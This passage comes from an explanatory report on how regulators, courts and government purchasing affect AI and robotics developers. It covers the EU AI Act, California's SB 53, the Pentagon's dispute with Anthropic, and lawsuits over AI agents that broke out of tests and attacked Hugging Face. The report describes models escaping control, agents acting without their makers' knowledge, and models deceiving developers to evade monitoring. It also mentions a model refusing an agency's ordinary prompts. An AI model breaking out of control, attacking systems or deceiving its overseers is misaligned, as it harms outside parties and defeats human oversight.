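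The evidence that the order caused these changes is unusually strong, because the Garante listed its conditions and OpenAI met most of them within weeks. OpenAI changed its policies and its product, but it did not have to retrain the model or remove Italians' data from it, which would have cost far more. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI contested the fine in court.

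### Cruise loses its permits

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about six metres.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It called the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information, because officials had not at first seen video of the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out what it showed.

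Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, although only California had ordered it to. By the end of the year it had recalled all 950 of its cars to change how their software behaved after a crash, its chief executive had resigned, and it had cut about a quarter of its staff. It returned to a few cities in 2024 with human safety drivers. That December GM stopped funding the robotaxis, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, citing growing competition and the further cost. The suspension had given competitors a year's head start, though it did not force GM's decision.

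Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, benefited most. It kept its permits, expanded in California, and by late 2024 was providing over 150,000 paid rides a week across its cities. Someone who opposes driverless cars altogether would see no net gain, because the work moved to another company. The regulator wanted safer operators and honest reports, so for its purposes the work may have moved to a better company.

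Cruise's fines from state and federal authorities came to only about $2 million. The loss of its permits did the damage.

### What the EU requires of large models

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. Since 2 August 2025, it has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

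The Act places heavier duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These developers must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. The dangers they must consider include chemical and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

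Because these duties are general, the Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that explains one way to meet them. A company that signs the chapter on safety and security agrees to write a safety framework and send a report on each of its most advanced models to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still binds Meta, which has to show in some other way that it complies.

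The Act has separate duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or assessing borrowers. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The official reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The postponement doesn't affect the rules for general-purpose models.

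### Is the maximum fine worth avoiding?

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and order corrective measures. It can also fine a model provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The 3 percent limit applies to providers with turnover above €500 million.

The rule of thumb from the beginning, that a company gives way when C < p × L, shows how much such a fine might matter. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €30 billion would face a maximum fine, L, of €900 million. It could avoid this by delaying a new model for three months to finish its safety work.

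The cost of the delay, C, depends on where it happens. Suppose that a fifth of the company's turnover, or €500 million a month, comes from the EU, and that the new model would add only 10 percent to turnover because most customers would keep paying for the older ones. Delaying it in the EU then costs €50 million a month, or €150 million over three months. Delaying it worldwide for the same period costs €750 million.

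| Probability of the maximum fine | Expected fine | Worth delaying in the EU (€150 million)? | Worth delaying worldwide (€750 million)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €45 million | No | No |
| 20% | €180 million | Yes | No |
| 50% | €450 million | Yes | No |
| 90% | €810 million | Yes | Yes |

The company would delay its release in the EU if it thought the chance of a maximum fine was above about 17 percent, but it would delay worldwide only if it thought the chance was above 83 percent. A European fine is therefore much more likely to delay the European release than to make the model safer everywhere. Actual fines tend to be below the maximum, which raises both thresholds.

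The AI Office can also cut a company off from the EU market, as Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports. This is a stronger threat than the fine. In the same example, a four-month exclusion would cost €2 billion, so even a 10 percent chance of it would outweigh the cost of the delay in Europe.

How seriously companies take either threat depends on whether the EU AI Office can investigate them properly. The office was adding 38 people when enforcement began. A report by the policy group Pour Demain, described in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

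### Four months of questions

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and asked about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the office. The duty to publish these summaries had already applied for a year, so many companies evidently did not feel obliged to comply until they could be fined.

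The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models gave the office a harder case. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the office found insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November the office sent them further questions. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In late November it was still gathering information and had announced no fine or finding against either company.

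The Act may not cover what went wrong. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the lawyers Constantin cites say this exempts the laboratories' tests. But the European Commission expects developers to notify it when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, which suggests that some duties begin well before release. If the lawyers are right, a developer could still run a dangerous experiment on an unreleased model while meeting every European duty for its released ones.

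The reporting duty has had some effect. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the summer's incidents before the public heard (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The duty to report was already in force, but the power to fine companies did not begin until two days later. However, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told journalists in Lisbon that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

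### Has European law changed any models?

The Commission credits its "technical compliance dialogues" with improving how developers assess and reduce risks. That may be true, but the Commission is judging its own work, and the dialogues are private. It is hard to find a developer that publicly says it trained a frontier model differently because of the Act.

European law has had a more visible effect on release dates. Google added privacy controls to its chatbot Bard after questions from the Irish data-protection regulator, and launched it in the EU in July 2023, about four months after the United States. At the same regulator's request, Meta paused a plan in June 2024 to train AI on Europeans' public posts, and it brought its AI assistant to the EU only in March 2025. Both delays came from privacy law, not the AI Act.

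A newer rule may affect products more directly. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), the provider of a general-purpose image tool breaks the ban if users could foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without much technical effort and the system lacks safeguards that reliably prevent this. Telling users not to make such images would probably not be enough, and the provider might have to filter the outputs or train the model to refuse.

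This rule would have covered what Grok did in January 2026, and a provider can't satisfy it by publishing a document. Fines for breaches can reach €35 million or 7 percent of turnover. On the first day of the ban, the Commission also used a separate law on online platforms to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). It is too early to say whether the image tools have changed.

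### What developers publish under SB 53

According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*, SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to describe, among other things, the thresholds at which a model could cause a catastrophe, the safeguards for such models, the use of outside assessors and the protection of unreleased models from theft. With each new model, the developer must also publish a report that includes the results of its catastrophic risk assessments.

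The law covers some work before release. A company must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, and must send assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

For developers that already had such a policy, the main change is that they are now legally required to follow it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model so capable at hacking. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied. Under SB 53 the dispute is about whether OpenAI broke the law, whereas a year earlier it would have been about a broken promise.

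A developer can still weaken its framework without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. They are capped at $1 million per violation, which is less than the imaginary developer above would lose by delaying its model in Europe for a day.

SB 53, California's law for frontier models, defines a reportable incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face, one of the most alarming accidents of 2026, injured nobody, so the law may not have required it to be reported.

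### Robots from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, will regulate robot design more directly than the AI Act regulates model design. It replaces a 2006 directive and covers machines sold in the EU wherever they are made, including humanoid robots from Chinese and American companies.

Suppose a warehouse robot uses machine learning to detect people and stop before it hits them, and its behaviour keeps changing as it works. Under the regulation, an independent body, not just the maker, has to assess this safety function before the robot goes on sale. It is less clear whether the same applies to software that stops learning before sale, as most robot software probably does.

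Makers must also keep a self-evolving robot within its defined task and space, and protect its controls against hacking. The robot must record data on its safety-related decisions, which the maker can use after an accident to show authorities what happened. A human supervisor must be able to stop autonomous mobile machines remotely.

These controls apply to the product itself and are aimed at accidents, though it will be some time before anyone can measure their effect. The regulation excludes weapons, so it does little about the armed robot dogs that worried the six companies behind the 2022 pledge.

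### Washington asks and California sues

In the United States, officials have mostly turned to general laws against unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed its summer inquiry into AI companies on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. At the time, it did not say whether it had found any violation, as Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing and privacy materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

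California went further on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls the case the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. Several states had already sued the company over harm to ChatGPT's users.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its models broke into Hugging Face and has called the attack a "warning shot". California alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety measures and, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), of obstructing the investigation by supplying little more than blog posts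 and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that Bonta's figure of 80 incidents refers to the complaint's claim that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Nobody has confirmed that these were 80 separate cyberattacks.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. In a statement quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), it pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards. Other laboratories' models have also escaped from tests, but that doesn't address the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own models.

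The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, under laws far older than SB 53. These laws give it a way to challenge how OpenAI tests unreleased models, which the newer AI laws barely cover. The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as violations by both of the OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted a violation for every Californian the company had misled. Bonta is also asking for the profits from the alleged misconduct and for an order making OpenAI test its models safely. Such an order could change a research programme, the highest of the four levels.

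The suit's effect so far is doubtful. OpenAI named its four outside assessors in the same week, but it must have been negotiating with them for some time, and it linked the programme to the White House accord. The earlier investigations may have had more influence. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to err on the side of openness. The FTC was already investigating by then, but OpenAI also had to explain embarrassing events from that summer.

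### Paperwork, small firms and withdrawal

The worry that a company can satisfy SB 53 with paperwork also applies to European law. Uuk describes an open letter in which three policy groups and several researchers, including Stuart Russell, warned that the most demanding European duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, for example on computing power and test results.

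Published safety promises can still have legal consequences later. California is suing OpenAI partly over its public assurances about safety, and a company that had promised nothing would be harder to accuse of deception. That risk may tempt companies to promise less, which is a good reason for a law to set the minimum content of a safety document.

The complaint that regulation crushes small firms is partly justified in Europe. The €15 million alternative in the fine formula would be three-quarters of the revenue of a company with an annual turnover of €20 million, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate. But the expensive duties apply to very large models that few small firms could afford to train, and SB 53 mostly spares small firms too. In July the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology companies, complained that Europe's response to the Hugging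 Face attack "has been silence", as quoted by Soares, rather than asking for leniency.

Companies sometimes withdraw a product, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in Italy, or keep it out of Europe for months. People there lose a useful service, and the risk remains everywhere else. But a temporary withdrawal can also lead a company to change its product, as OpenAI changed ChatGPT to get its Italian users back.

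Companies find it harder to withdraw from the place where they are based. Despite OpenAI's warning about SB 1047, the industry has stayed in California under the milder SB 53. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that put AI-related venture capital in the state at $366 billion in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. That is good evidence that SB 53 has not scared investors away, but the law costs large developers so little that we can't infer from it how they would respond to a strict one.

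## What can government buyers make developers build, change or drop?

A government can also influence a developer by buying from it. It can set conditions without passing a law, and a company that dislikes them can refuse to sell. Governments can use their spending to get safeguards added or removed, and in 2026 the US Department of Defense tried to get safeguards removed.

### How a buyer influences a seller

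Government buyers can influence what a company makes by writing specifications, such as requiring a remote stop button on every robot. They can guarantee demand by ordering thousands of units before anyone has built one, so the maker knows it will recover its design costs. Contract terms govern what happens after the sale, such as whether the seller may train its next model on the buyer's data. Governments can also bar a supplier from government contracts, and sometimes tell their other suppliers not to use its products.

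How much a threat to stop buying can achieve depends on how much the company sells to the buyer and on who else could supply the product. Suppose encrypted controls would cost a robot maker $3 million. A police department whose orders bring in $200,000 of profit can't get them by threatening to leave. An army whose orders bring in $10 million could succeed if the maker believes the threat. But if nobody else makes a suitable robot, the maker may put the chance of losing the army at only 20 percent. Its expected loss is then $2 million, less than the cost of the controls, so it refuses.

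A small buyer can still get what it wants by paying for the change itself.

### Five thousand cars with airbags

In the mid-1980s the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, ordered 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver-side airbags. American carmakers had resisted airbags for years, arguing partly that customers would not pay for them. General Motors had offered them in the 1970s but stopped after selling about 10,000 cars with them.

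The order was less than 0.05 percent of the roughly 11 million new cars Americans bought in 1985, but it was large enough for Ford to put an airbag into an ordinary family car. Ford soon offered the same airbag to other customers. In 1986 Ford asked federal regulators to let carmakers meet a new safety rule for several years with a driver's airbag and an ordinary passenger belt, and the regulators agreed. By the 1990 model year Chrysler had made driver's airbags standard in its American-built cars, and in 1991 Congress passed a law requiring airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year.

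The safety rule explains much of this. In July 1984 the Department of Transportation required carmakers to phase in automatic crash protection from the 1987 models. Insurers were also campaigning for airbags, and Mercedes already sold them in the United States. But carmakers could comply without airbags by fitting seat belts that fastened themselves, and many did. The GSA's order probably helps explain why Ford was ready to choose airbags instead, and why it lobbied for a rule that favoured them. There is much less reason to think the order influenced Chrysler.

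### The Pentagon's terms for Claude

Anthropic began supplying US defence and intelligence agencies in 2024, but the relationship later collapsed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret security clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

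That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials demanded that Anthropic drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, both of which had been in its terms with the Pentagon from the start.

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Anthropic was therefore resisting a purchasing rule that also applied to all its competitors.

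Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because using the act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

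Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies that depended on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

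The formal notices reached Anthropic on 4 March. The Vanguard USA reports that there were two, each under a different procurement law. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, emailed Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here."

### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but said the contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and using its AI to direct autonomous weapons independently. The wording on weapons applied where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. After public criticism, OpenAI negotiated clearer wording on surveillance. xAI had agreed to lawful use in classified systems a few days before OpenAI's deal. Google signed in April, on terms that gave it no veto over the government's lawful decisions.

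These companies' positions differ from Anthropic's, even though all of them except xAI publicly named much the same two dangers. If the Pentagon changed its policy to let a drone choose and kill its own targets, OpenAI's limit on weapons would loosen too, whereas Anthropic's would have stayed the same. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called the technical safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

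The Pentagon's threat was believable because it had several suppliers to choose from, but it relied on Anthropic somewhat more than Hegseth suggested. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed. Even if an army signs with a new supplier in a day, replacing a model already built into its systems takes months.

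### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts:

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
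| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the judges | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Steps the Pentagon skipped | A serious error | A harmless error |

In California, Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked, but ruled that it could not punish a company for its speech. She found that officials had recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic before Hegseth's announcement, and that Michael wrote his four-page justification one business day after it. She held that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She also struck down Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and stopped most of the agencies involved from carrying out the president's order.

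The Washington case went worse for Anthropic from the beginning. In April the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. The judges, quoted by MeriTalk, compared "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the needs of an army at war. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026).

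In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports their view that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Under their reading of the law, a supplier can be a risk without intending any harm. Mondaq explains that ordinary model training, guardrails and contractual limits can count as "manipulation" if they might disrupt what the government is doing. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress was worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company openly building safety restrictions into its product.

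The majority could distinguish Lin's ruling because the laws define the risk differently. The courts' disagreement about motive is harder to reconcile because they looked at the same events. The government's best evidence is that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and lost the Pentagon's business only when he refused its terms. Lin's best evidence is Trump and Hegseth's abuse of the company, and the email about a new contract. Perhaps Anthropic lost the contract because it refused the terms, and was then punished because of the publicity. Lin thought the Pentagon might well have quietly made a deal afterwards.

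On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, complaining that the judges had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

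### Can an army depend on a model with limits?

The Pentagon does not want to discover during combat that an AI model refuses a task, or that its supplier considers the use a breach of contract. For example, a ship defending itself against a swarm of drones might need an AI system to pick targets faster than a sailor could approve them. Katsas raised a similar worry, that a "critical defense system" that relied on Claude might "fail to engage". Michael also claimed that Anthropic had proposed in December that officials telephone the company for permission whenever they needed an exception.

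The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. It adds that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. Voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon, but they have no such power over Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon says it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, so it can present the dispute as being about who decides how the military uses Claude.

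Anthropic's case also begins with reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Firing at the wrong people is also a reliability failure, and the company that trained and tested a model may know its weaknesses better than a general does. On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law had not kept pace with AI. A government might lawfully hold scattered records about millions of people, far too many for analysts to study. With AI it could study them all, so a promise to obey the law offers less protection than it once did. If the Pentagon plans neither use, the limits barely restrict it today, but they would matter if a later secretary changed the plan.

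Anthropic also said it could not interfere, because it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and cannot change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Lin found this undisputed. By the summer, the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could switch off the model remotely and argued instead that it might secretly train its views into the next version.

There is little evidence for that fear. One incident the government kept citing involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude refused some prompts in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Still, a company can train a model to refuse things, and a buyer can't test every situation in advance. That is a legitimate reason to buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. There is a weaker case for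 keeping Claude out of contractors' military work, since many of them make weapons, but it doesn't justify Hegseth's attempt to stop them using Claude for anything.

### Why exclusion costs more than a lost sale

If Anthropic had earned the full $200 million over two years, the contract would have brought in $100 million a year. That is about 0.7 percent of the $14 billion annual revenue rate the company had announced two weeks before the break. On this comparison alone, Anthropic could easily afford to refuse.

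The exclusion threatened much more revenue than the contract was worth. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients linked to the Pentagon, and cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least two billion, the threatened loss was at least 20 times the contract's annual value. The estimate is Anthropic's own, but the government offered nothing to rebut it.

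A designation can affect a developer's sales to other companies because some of those companies supply the government. An aircraft maker might use Claude to write maintenance software for the air force and to answer its own staff's questions about holidays. Once the Pentagon's contracting officer applies the FASCSA order to a contract, the aircraft maker must remove Claude from that work and check that its subcontractors have done the same. It may still use Claude to answer staff questions, but it must make a "reasonable inquiry" before promising that this use is separate from the contract work. A cautious manager may find it simpler to drop Claude everywhere.

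The damage to Anthropic went beyond the legal ban because companies were afraid. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the designation, and one partner switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract that had nothing to do with weapons. Government lawyers later backed away in court from Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, and by that spring the ban had no legal effect, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*. But Hegseth had said it took effect immediately, and in the almost four weeks before Lin suspended it on 26 March, many defence contractors began looking for ways to stop relying on Claude.

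Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, in what Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* calls the largest stock-market listing so far. Lin's orders had kept the widest measures out of force since March, so the listing is weak evidence of whether Anthropic could have survived them. On 20 November, Michael called Anthropic "definitely" a supply-chain risk on television.

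A company facing such a loss should have given way, according to the rule of thumb. Anthropic may have refused because it doubted that the courts would let the government carry out its threat, because it valued its reputation among customers and recruits, including the 38 employees of AI companies who filed a brief supporting its case, or because it sincerely held the position it stated. The National Law Review warns that the government could now use the same power against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs. Smaller suppliers will find it hard to resist, since a start-up with one large military contract could hardly afford to fight two lawsuits over it.

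### Safeguards that buyers add and remove

The Pentagon got Anthropic to drop most of its restrictions, but not the last two. Even before the dispute, government demand had changed the product. Since March 2025 the military has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers. The ordinary Claude has safeguards that watch for harmful activity and can intervene, while Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon also allowed offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence.

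These are changes at the second and third levels, to a written policy and a product, and the customer almost certainly caused them. Some are sensible, since an analyst who studies terrorist messages needs a model that will read them. But they all loosen restrictions, as did most of the changes that Pentagon buyers obtained from other developers in 2026.

Government buyers can make developers who want their business document their security controls and submit to outside checks. A cloud service must pass a federal security review called FedRAMP before agencies can put sensitive data into it. Claude received authorisation at the highest level for unclassified work in June 2025. These requirements have produced more concrete improvements than most voluntary pledges.

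Rules specifically for buying AI have changed with each administration. In autumn 2024 President Biden's budget office issued a memorandum telling agencies to put terms on testing, monitoring and serious incidents into contracts for AI that could affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum applied to new tenders from late March 2025, but President Trump's budget office replaced it in early April, so it had less than two weeks to affect developers. The replacement kept some protections, including a ban on training commercial models with non-public government data unless the agency agrees.

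Trump added a different kind of condition in July 2025 with the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, under which agencies may buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Under guidance issued that December, agencies must ask vendors for documents such as usage policies and summaries of how a model works, and must let users report outputs that break the rules.

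It is hard to find a model that clearly changed because of the order. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in the autumn of 2025, within months of it. They may have been responding to the order, but both had already been working on the problem, and they have many private customers who dislike being lectured. Large developers mostly publish the documents the guidance asks for anyway.

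The demand that began at GenAI.mil also spread to civilian purchasing. In March 2026 the GSA proposed a contract clause that would require AI suppliers to license their systems for "any lawful Government purpose". If agencies adopt such terms widely, a developer will have to choose between keeping its own restrictions and selling to the federal government at all. Congress could also use purchasing rules to add a safeguard, and The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would make the Pentagon's large AI suppliers report incidents.

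### Police departments and their robots

City governments buy far fewer robots than the Pentagon buys software licences, and their decisions have affected the police more than the manufacturers.

A California law requires elected officials to approve how local police use military equipment. On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted eight to three for a policy that let police use robots to kill as a last resort when lives were at risk. The department had no armed robots and said it did not plan to give them guns, but it wanted the option of sending in a robot carrying an explosive charge. Police in Dallas had killed a gunman that way in 2016. After a week of protests and national press coverage, the board reversed itself, also by eight to three, and sent the question back to a committee.

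The protesters won a written policy within a week. No manufacturer had to change anything, because police had bought the robots to inspect bombs and would have improvised the weapon themselves. The pledge that six robot makers had signed that October didn't help because it could not bind their customers.

Boston Dynamics, one of those six, leased a Spot robot to New York's police department, which painted it blue and called it Digidog. Videos of it at a home invasion in the Bronx and in a public housing block caused an outcry in early 2021, and that April the department cut short the $94,000 contract. Two years later a new mayor, Eric Adams, brought Digidog back, and the city announced it would spend $750,000 on two of the robots.

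The cancellation lasted only until the politics behind it changed. There is no sign that Boston Dynamics altered Spot to win the city back. It had little reason to, because New York was one small customer among hundreds, and people objected to the police having such a robot at all, which no new feature could fix.

### Buying nothing from China

American restrictions on Chinese robots began with drones. In 2019 DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the drone market, released a "Government Edition" for the US Department of the Interior, which feared that data from its drones might reach China. This version could not send flight data over the internet. In January 2020 the department still grounded nearly all of its roughly 800 drones, because they were made in China or had Chinese parts.

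DJI had changed its product to satisfy a buyer and still lost the business. Congress then barred federal agencies from buying Chinese drones, with some exceptions, starting in December 2023. Two years later the ban extended to purchases made with federal grants. A ban based on where a company comes from may protect the buyer from spying, but it gives DJI no reason to make a safer drone, because changing the product would not lift the ban.

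The ban has had more influence on American companies. Skydio, a Californian drone maker which started out selling to hobbyists, stopped selling consumer drones in 2023 to concentrate on businesses, police and the military. DJI's low prices were probably one reason, but the decision was much easier because government buyers could not choose DJI.

Congress is considering the same treatment for ground robots. The American Security Robotics Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in March 2026, would stop federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots, including humanoids, from China and other countries that the United States considers adversaries. The Pentagon also keeps a list of companies that it says work with the Chinese military, and since June 2026 it has been barred from signing contracts with them. Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars and robots, challenged its listing. According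 to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the D.C. Circuit found procedural errors but left the designation in place.

A federal ban would probably cost Unitree little, because it sells its robot dogs and humanoids mainly to buyers outside the US government. The company would lose more if American universities and companies also stopped buying, either because they depend on federal grants or because they expect a wider ban. American makers such as Boston Dynamics would gain customers who could no longer choose a much cheaper machine. Whether those customers got safer robots would depend on what else their contracts required.

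## What do export controls change, and for whom?

Export controls limit what American companies may sell to foreigners or share with them, whereas the bans on Chinese drones and robots limit what American agencies may buy.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology, most of which have both military and civilian uses. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, the customer and the customer's planned use. BIS considers some applications case by case and others under a "presumption of denial", which means it will almost certainly refuse them.

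Under US law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. If a chip company in California hires a Chinese engineer on a work visa, it needs a licence before anyone shows her controlled design files, because the law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. The company wouldn't need a licence if she were a permanent resident.

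Governments use most export controls to deny a capability to others. A licensing officer asks whether a chip might reach the Chinese army, not whether its buyer tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Any safety improvement is at best a side effect, and in the 1990s one set of controls made products less safe.

### Weak encryption for foreigners

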